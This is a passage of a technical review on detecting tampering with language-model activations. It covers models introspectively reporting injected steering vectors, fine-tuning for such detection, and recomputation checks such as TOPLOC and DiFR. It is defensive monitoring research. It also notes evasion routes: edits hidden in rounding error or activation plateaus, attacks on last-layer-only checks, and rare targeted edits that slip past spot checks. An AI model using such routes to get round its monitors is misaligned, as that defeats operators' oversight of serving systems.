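Gemma's base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. To find out when the ability to detect injections appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. It first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, only trains the model to imitate good answers.

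The researchers then varied the training themselves. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model scores about zero if it cannot distinguish the two kinds of trial.

| OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Developers' copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' copy after DPO | +9.8 |
| Researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
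| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The ability seems to come from comparing better and worse answers during training. The subject of the training data mattered little, since removing any one subject area did not eliminate the effect. The ability is therefore a side effect of training for other purposes, so an operator would have to test whether each new version of a model still has it.

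Assistant training also seems to suppress models' reports of being altered. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the direction associated with refusal in Gemma's activation space, detection at a fairly low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

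At those rates, if an intruder edited one conversation in 10,000, the alarm would produce more than 1,100 false positives for each edit it detected. Removing the refusal direction also makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a company would be unlikely to do this to a model its customers use.

A less damaging method worked better. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to the output of one feed-forward network on every run. They used 8,000 examples, each with a correct answer stating whether there had been an injection, covering 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives. The vector also helped when the injection came at a later layer than the one where the vector was added. The researchers take this as evidence that the vector strengthens an existing ability and makes the model more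 likely to report what it detects.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can contain evidence of an injection and still answer "no" when asked about it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Latent Introspection*, using a stricter version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked whether there had been an injection. The only remaining trace was in the model's cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

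Asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had not detected the injection. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word that layer favours. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. When these answered "no" after an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than in control trials.

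Prompting brought some of this signal into the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a document that explained how it could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without one. But the best of the 24 prompts they tried asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, and came with meaningless filler text. Its accuracy was 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model can make another do worse than guessing.

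### Training a model to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models specifically for this task. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for 500 concepts. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, meant to preserve the models' general abilities. The other half were mostly about detecting steering, and the chat examples among them came in four kinds:

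- in 50%, the researchers added a concept vector and the model had to name the concept
- in 25%, they added a vector while the prompt suggested a different concept
- in 12.5%, they added random noise of the same size, which the model had to reject
- in 12.5%, they added nothing

The table shows results on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly |
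|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the seven models gave a false positive on clean inputs in this test, but that result depended on the setup. When the researchers moved the injection to other token positions on Gemma, the false positive rate was 4 to 6%. When they trained Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an injection every time.

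The trained models recognised only certain directions, as the signal-to-noise formula for a matched filter predicts. The researchers computed vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Gemma detected 91% of those from a logistic regression probe, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors. It detected 1% of those from principal component analysis, where the similarity was 0.29, and none of the random vectors. The last result is partly intended, because the model was trained to reject noise. That training reduces false positives, but it also makes the model less suitable as a general alarm for edits of any kind.

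The training damaged the models' other abilities, Gemma's most of all. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at half strength recovered most of the loss, bringing the scores to 70.9% and 78.1%, but the model then detected only 43% of injections. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

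### Why detection did not bring resistance

The models trained to detect steering were easier to steer than the originals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions and steered the original and trained versions of five models towards a particular wrong answer to each. Averaged over six steering strengths, all five trained models gave the wrong answer more often than their originals. The increase was smallest for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24.2% to 28.6%, and largest for Gemma, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

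Part of this difference comes from incoherent answers, which could not count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent under the same steering and gave the wrong answer clearly.

The safety results are more worrying because the trained model complied with more harmful requests even without steering. On 100 harmful requests, the original Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% and the trained version with 23%. When the researchers added a vector that encourages compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. Other studies have found that light fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intends it to.

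Experiments on Gemma suggest why detection did not help. After an injection at layer 28, later layers gradually turn the resulting change in activations towards one shared direction, whatever the concept. The average cosine similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer. When the researchers added the final form of the change directly at layer 41, the model was as likely to report a detection as after a full injection. This direction drives the model's report, but training did not reward the model for using it to cancel the injected vector, so the vector still affects the answer as before.

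A model can serve as an alarm even if it cannot resist an edit, because software outside the model can stop the response when the model reports one. But the operator would have to either run the trained model, which is weaker than the original, or keep it as a separate checker and apply it to the original's activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test the second option.

### Self-knowledge, anomaly detection or artefact

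The simplest objection to these experiments is that an injection may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a more sensitive measure on Llama 3.1 8B. It compared the logits of "yes" and "no", the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A strong injection at the first layer shifted the logits towards "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

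*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar comparison on 14 open models. On average, injection shifted the answer to the detection question no more than the answers to factual questions, though the difference ranged from 4.1 more in one Qwen model to 2.8 less in another. The post suggests that an injection makes the model less sure of whatever it would have answered. A confident "no" moves towards "yes", and in several models a confident "yes" to a question such as whether the Earth is round moves towards "no". In another test, the models were about as likely to confirm an injected thought about oceans when the vector represented something unrelated as when it represented oceans.

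A *Latent Introspection* researcher replied in the comments that steering was still active while these models answered, which adds noise and pushes them to name the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before their model answered, and it could still often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lost confidence alone does not easily explain this. Their evidence that the model can tell whether a concept was injected is weaker. Answers to plain factual questions hardly changed, but answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points, and in several conditions by more than answers to the question about injection.

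Injecting a vector can push a model towards answering "yes" in general, and a task without a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. At the best layer and strength, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but it could do this only when the injection came in the early layers. A general push towards "yes" cannot select one sentence out of ten, so the model must have used information about where the change was.

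*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) develops this task further to answer the critics. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model has to give the altered word's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier output to use as a clue, and no second model has to grade the answer. The table gives averages over six sets of labels.

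| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing a position. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so these figures are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts.

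Zou and colleagues also identified the attention heads responsible. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help choose the position. In one experiment, they combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model named the later heads' position in about 38 to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' position in 3 to 5%. When they reset the middle-layer heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly answered "none", even if the later heads still carried the position. A simple loss of confidence would not produce this split between detecting a change and locating it.

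Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The usual experiment makes the model's state unusual on exactly the trials in which its activations are edited, so a correct answer may mean only that the model detected something unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but nobody edited its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the usual test with very few false positives, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

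Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an abnormal internal state is itself a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on that state and not on the model's earlier output. They also put the concept words into the prompt without an injection, and the models rarely picked out their positions, which shows that the word alone does not produce the effect. However, they did not try the stronger test of telling a model it is obsessed.

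The models respond much more to directions that carry meaning for them than to random ones, so "generic anomaly detection" also overstates what they can do. Zou and colleagues found that with random vectors of the same size, the models identified the position less often than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no response to random noise, and Lindsey found only a weak one. Zou and colleagues found the same tendency among concepts. The concepts that the models located well differed from the others less in the size of the change than in how closely the change matched what the attention heads read.

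### Which disputes matter for an alarm

These reports can serve as an alarm whether or not they amount to self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues reserve that term for a model that represents its own states as states. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation gets too large. The program has no self-knowledge by their definition, but it would still be useful to an operator if it worked. The model also doesn't need to name the concept. A name could help an investigation, but models wrongly guessed "apple" so often that investigators should not rely on it.

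The dispute over a general push towards "yes" matters less than it seems. If an edit shifts the answer to every question, the operator could ask whether the Earth is flat and compare the model's logits with their usual values. This would detect the edit as long as ordinary conversations did not cause the same shift. Hahami and colleagues and *Introspection or entropy?* both compare different questions under the same injection, so their results do not show how much the logits shift across harmless traffic.

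An alarm needs to distinguish edited activations from strange prompts. An edit means that somebody has got into the serving system and the operator should check the machines, whereas a strange prompt may come from a novelist or a role-playing game. If the alarm reports both as injections, engineers will investigate many harmless conversations and have no way to tell which reports to take seriously.

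The published false positive rates come from small numbers of nearly identical prompts, so they cannot establish how often the alarm would go off falsely in a real service. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials with no false positives, and the trials should resemble the service's real traffic. Lindsey used 100, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 125. These experiments all edited activations directly, and none tested whether a model can report a backdoor or a prompt injection.

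Another weakness is that the alarm runs inside the system under attack, so whoever can edit the activations may also be able to change the report. Even when nobody tries to hide an edit, the last few layers can remove a signal that was clear just before them. Operators could avoid those layers by reading the signal directly, and Zou and colleagues suggest doing so at their middle-layer heads. But operators would then be running a probe instead of asking the model, and they would have to calibrate it on examples of edits, like any other probe.

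## The case for recomputing activations and comparing them

Recomputation needs no examples of edits. The operator runs the same tokens through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the activations match. If h is the recorded activation at the edited layer and h_ref is the recomputed one, an edit leaves

h − h_ref = αv + rounding error

The content of the prompt cancels out, so a novelist's strange request causes no more of a mismatch than an ordinary one. The comparison works for any direction v, including one that no defender has listed. To go undetected, the edit also has to be small enough to be mistaken for rounding error, which is far smaller than the natural variation between prompts. Supporters therefore treat tampering as a question of fact that the operator can settle by repeating the computation, provided that the attacker does not also control the trusted copy.

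The second run takes less compute than the first because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process it together with the prompt in a single pass, while the model had to write it one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single pass handles three to five times as many tokens per second. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for a check at 1% of the original run. Its formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, but the verifier has to process the answer too, so *DiFR*'s more cautious estimate is safer for planning.

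### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store activations with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. The bf16 format, which is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Processors usually keep more digits while they add, but they still round eventually.

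In a live service, the order of additions depends on how many requests the server is processing together, because the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into parts (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), consider this, rather than a race between processor cores, the main reason that the same prompt gets different answers. In their experiment, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

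The type of processor, the way a model is split across several processors and the implementation of attention also affect the order. How much the results change depends on the number format. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect on models that turn text into vectors. Changing the batch size moved the results by at most about 0.0000001 in a 32-bit format and 0.0001 in a 16-bit format, but by up to 0.03 in an 8-bit format.

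Even tiny differences can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics processor produced different text from the first run. A verifier that generated its own answer would often compare two unrelated texts. Feeding the recorded tokens into the trusted copy keeps the two runs aligned.

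### Exact matches and tolerances

Some developers try to make honest runs agree exactly. The argument for doing so is that any tolerance for rounding error gives a cheating provider some room to hide changes. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and another popular serving program, SGLang, have adopted methods that give the same result for any batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that enforces identical results, so a verifier only has to test whether they are equal. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that ordinary serving software is already repeatable if the verifier knows enough about the original run, such as what else was in the batch. Cankaya also reproduced every bit of a run from one type of NVIDIA processor on another type by imitating the first processor's arithmetic in software.

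Many services run a mixture of hardware and software and do not record all of this information, so their verifiers need a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues choose the tolerance using a calibration set. They run the model on every configuration they consider honest, measure how far each departs from the reference, and flag only larger departures.

Deciding which configurations count as honest takes judgement. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to another widely used program changed the results about as much as keeping vLLM but storing its cache of earlier tokens in a less precise 8-bit format. The researchers wanted to detect that format change, so they left the other program out of the honest set. Including it would have raised the tolerance enough to hide the change.

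### TOPLOC step by step

Storing every activation for later comparison would take too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the record to a few bytes per token.

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations and keeps the 128 numbers of largest magnitude, along with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The arithmetic uses remainders of whole numbers, so this step adds no rounding error, and two more bytes record the divisor.
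3. The provider sends these 258 bytes with the text.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy in one pass and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
5. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own numbers. At a position that the provider did not keep, the polynomial gives an essentially arbitrary value, which will usually count as a mismatch.
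6. A stored number consists of an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. In bf16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the numbers whose exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8.

Storing the last layer's activations in full for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000 bytes, roughly a thousand times as much. The polynomial is also smaller than a plain list of positions and values, which would take 768 bytes.

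The method keeps the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. A small number is often the difference between two large ones that nearly cancel, so a slight error in either can change it completely. Ong and colleagues tested this at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. Among the 128 largest numbers from each answer, 99.5% of the exponents matched exactly, and only one across all answers was off by 100 or more. When they compared all 4,096 numbers from each answer, 91.5% of the exponents matched and about 16,000 were off by 100 or more.

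The next table shows how far apart honest and altered runs were.

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of processors | at most 20 |
| Implementation of attention | at most 28 |
| *Threshold* | *38* |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the subject of poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise vitamins | at least 95 |
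| A different model | at least 125 |

The processor tests used 400 prompts with 512 new tokens each, on three models. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, and its abstract reports 100% accuracy. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of the same results. The wide gap is good evidence that the method can detect changes this large, but the error rate on new traffic could still be above zero.

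Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and bf16 computation, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or to a model's weights to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that a single threshold for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save money. TOPLOC also checks only that the activations fit the text, not how the provider chose each token.

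### DiFR's two versions

Token-DiFR, the first version, does check the choice of tokens. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness. In vLLM, the program adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can work out which token the provider should have picked. The score for each token is

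score = (logit + T × noise for the verifier's token) − (logit + T × noise for the provider's token)

where T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Suppose T is 1, token A has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and token B has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider picks B and gets a score of 0. A provider that returned A would score 0.3. A score this small could come from rounding, so the verifier caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs.

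The provider has to use a known seed and sampling method but needs to send only the text. Without the seed, a verifier could still measure how likely the text is under the trusted model, but Karvonen and colleagues found this measure easy to manipulate.

Activation-DiFR, the second version, compares activations. Both sides multiply the activation a by the same random matrix P, which reduces thousands of numbers to k numbers, often 8 or 32. The verifier then measures the distance between the two results:

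d = ‖P·a_provider − P·a_verifier‖

A random projection shrinks a difference by about the same factor regardless of its direction, so an edit stays about as large relative to rounding error as it was before. The verifier therefore does not need to know the edit's direction.

The researchers tested three models in nine configurations each, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The last column covers only false positive rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 still corresponds to random guessing.

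| Change | Version | Tokens per check | AUROC | AUROC at low false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | Token | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | Activation | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | Token | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | Activation | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong random seed | Token | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
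| Wrong random seed | Activation | 16 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

Comparing activations reveals a change in the computation after a few tokens, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same. It cannot reveal a wrong seed, because the seed does not affect how the model processes a given text. The AUROC of 0.867 in that row is probably an artefact of comparing runs on one type of processor with honest runs from several types, and the apparent detection disappears at low false positive rates. The token version did detect the small temperature change when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

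Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.999 in the low range, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. When the provider and verifier ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on different processors, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

In November 2025 the researchers tried the token version on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two companies' scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of them used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch shows that the provider ran something other than the reference, but an investigator still has to find out what.

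Neither TOPLOC's tests nor DiFR's included activation steering. Both methods would probably detect strong steering, since the activation version of DiFR can detect the small errors caused by quantization. But nobody has measured how weak an edit they could detect.

### TensorCommitments and the last layer

A full rerun requires a verifier with enough hardware to run the model. *TensorCommitments* proposes a way for a verifier without a graphics processor to check small parts of the computation.

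1. The provider keeps the residual stream after every layer and fits a polynomial in several variables to all these numbers.
2. From the polynomial it computes a commitment, a 48-byte code that it publishes with the answer. If the cryptography holds, the provider cannot later claim that the numbers were different.
3. The verifier then picks some layers and some entries within them.
4. The provider reveals those entries and the numbers that went into them, with proofs that they match the commitment.
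5. The verifier uses the model's weights to recompute each entry from its inputs, and allows a small tolerance.

The commitment alone does not show that the numbers are correct, because a provider can commit to the results of a tampered run. Detection depends on the sampled recalculations. If the verifier picks the altered layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's entries is wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier tests m of them, then

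chance of detection = p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^m]

With p = 0.5, ρ = 5% and m = 50, the chance is 46%. Direct edits are hard to catch with this kind of check. If someone adds a steering vector after layer 20, every later layer processes the altered activation correctly, so only one step would fail the check. A full rerun would show a difference at layer 20 and at later layers.

For a 512-token run of Llama 2 13B that took 10.2 seconds, the scheme added 98.6 milliseconds for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the verifier. Proving whole layers cryptographically takes far longer. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one run of Llama 2 70B took about 13.9 hours, most of it spent carrying out the computation in a form suitable for proofs, though a verifier without the weights could check the result in 46 seconds.

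*TensorCommitments* also criticises TOPLOC for checking only the last layer. A change in an earlier layer can alter the answer while barely changing the last layer's largest numbers. In tests against attacks designed to exploit this weakness, the new scheme improved on TOPLOC's median detection by 12% for noise added inside the network and by 48% for tampered prompts. It also did better against providers that cut costs, which had no particular reason to protect the last layer. It detected 90% of switches to 4-bit computation, compared with 62% for TOPLOC, and 92% of cases where the provider replaced layers with cheaper approximations, compared with 73%.

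These comparisons need some caution because the same evaluation gives a detection accuracy of 0% for comparing the last layer's raw activations, but 82.59% for TOPLOC, which stores a compressed part of those activations. The criticism is still sound in principle, but it applies to what TOPLOC stores and not to recomputation in general, because a verifier that reruns the model obtains the activations of every layer anyway. The provider would need about 258 bytes per token, instead of 8, to record a TOPLOC proof at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

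### Checking a sample of responses

An operator doesn't have to recheck every response. If it rechecks a random share r of them and someone has altered n, the chance that at least one altered response is in the sample is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 1% of responses are rechecked at random (r = 1%) and 500 have been altered (n = 500), the chance of catching at least one altered response is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. This assumes that a recheck always recognises an altered response. If it recognises only 62% of them, the chance is still 1 − 0.9938^500, or about 95.5%.

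Random spot checks are much worse at finding a rare, targeted edit than a widespread one. If the attacker alters only five responses, a 1% sample has a 4.9% chance of including at least one of them. An operator worried about such attacks has to recheck nearly everything, or at least all the responses where an edit could do serious damage.

False positives also add up. Suppose the 500 altered responses are among a million, and the operator rechecks about 10,000, of which about five are altered. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms alongside those five, while a rate of 0.01% would produce about one. This is a strong reason to record the details of each run and aim for exact matches.

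### Attacks that recompute perfectly

Recomputation detects altered computation, but not bad inputs or weights that the trusted copy shares. A prompt injection passes the test because the trusted copy receives the same hostile text and computes the same activations. TOPLOC could detect the hidden instruction about tacos only because the verifier used the prompt without it. If the provider's log had included the instruction as part of the prompt, the activations would have matched. A backdoor in the weights also passes if the trusted copy has the same weights. Finding one requires other methods, such as checking why the model produced its output.

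However, recomputation can account for edits that the operator has approved. If a log records which steering vector the provider applied, and where, the verifier can apply the same vector in the trusted copy. Any remaining difference beyond the tolerance then comes from something not in the log.

The efficient single pass needs the finished answer, and a check made after delivery cannot block a harmful response. The operator could hold each answer until the check finishes, but users would wait longer, and checking all traffic would cost perhaps a fifth to a third as much as generating it. *LLM-42* describes a system that rechecks tokens during generation and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. The system is designed to make results repeatable, and its checker runs inside the same service that an intruder might control.

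## Do networks treat unnatural activations differently?

Recomputation can compare the edited layer directly, but most other detectors depend on how the rest of the network reacts to an edit. If an intruder edits layer 20 and the monitor reads layer 30, the ten layers of computation in between might shrink the edit until little remains to detect. They might also react to it in a way they never react to ordinary text, which would give the monitor a new signal. Experiments since 2024 have found signs of both effects.

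### Activation plateaus

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured how a small language model reacts to changes near its first layer. They took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, altered it, ran the remaining layers and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed. In one version they rotated the activation without changing its length:

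a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original activation, ‖a‖ is its length, and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. Keeping the length fixed separates the effect of direction from the effect of length.

When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Rotating an activation that far by adding a perpendicular vector would require one 84% as long as the activation. When they started from a random point, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. They called the flat area around a real activation a plateau, but warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

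Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two plateaus by taking two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". They moved from one prompt's activation to the other's in 50 equal steps and measured the change in the last layer. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. The researchers concluded that the activation space contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts often share a region.

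The same jump appeared on average across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Untrained models did not show it, and it became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested. The paper also mentions similar results for several other model families but not for Gemma, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma 2.

An edit that stays on a plateau therefore leaves only a weak trace in the last layers, but it also has little effect on the output, so missing it is less dangerous than it first appears. However, these experiments used short prompts and tested one prediction at a time, so they don't show whether many small shifts could add up over a long answer.

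### Which directions the network corrects

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Researchers think language models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, a scheme called superposition. The directions for different concepts must then overlap slightly, so each active concept adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes with these concepts should suppress this noise while still responding to the concepts.

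Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at layer 2, by the same method as before, and read the response at the second-to-last layer. For each direction they recorded the angle at which the response crossed a fixed threshold, taking the median over 30 short texts. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and fitted this model:

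response = F( Σ wᵢ · |fᵢ · v|^p )

Here v is the perturbation, each fᵢ is a direction, wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it, and F is some function of the total. If p is 2, a mixture of two directions has as much effect as either one alone, once the researchers have adjusted for the network's sensitivity to each. If p is above 2, the network responds less to a mixture than to either direction alone, so the pure directions have a special status. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

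| Direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Frequently active features from a learned list | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | Automated search for directions that most change a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
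| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | No information about the model | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. As the researchers turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is consistent but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that the sine of the angle has to be larger than for either direction alone by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 6% when p is 2.4. The true effect may be stronger, since the tested directions only approximate the concepts the model uses. In an artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Sensitivity varies much more between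 directions, by up to about 70 times in one measure.

Plateaus might have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. Either way, the effect on a monitor is the same. The network suppresses random noise more than movement towards a concept, and steering vectors usually represent concepts, so an intruder who steers along a contrastive direction is using one of the directions the network corrects least.

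### Why steering vectors are so large

Layers also counteract one another during ordinary use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

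Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction helps explain why steering needs such strong vectors. It probably doesn't cause plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but not this kind of correction. The correction could matter to a detector that scores the change from layer to layer, since a layer that cancels part of an injected vector would make an abnormal change. The paper did not test this with injected vectors.

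Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large an effective steering vector is. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. They tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the last token's activation. As a reference, they replaced that activation with the one from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the reference effect.

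| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the one from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add a steering vector as large as the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers subtracted it again a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into a form that would persist after its removal. Both results help a monitor, because an intruder needs a large edit and the next few layers still depend on it.

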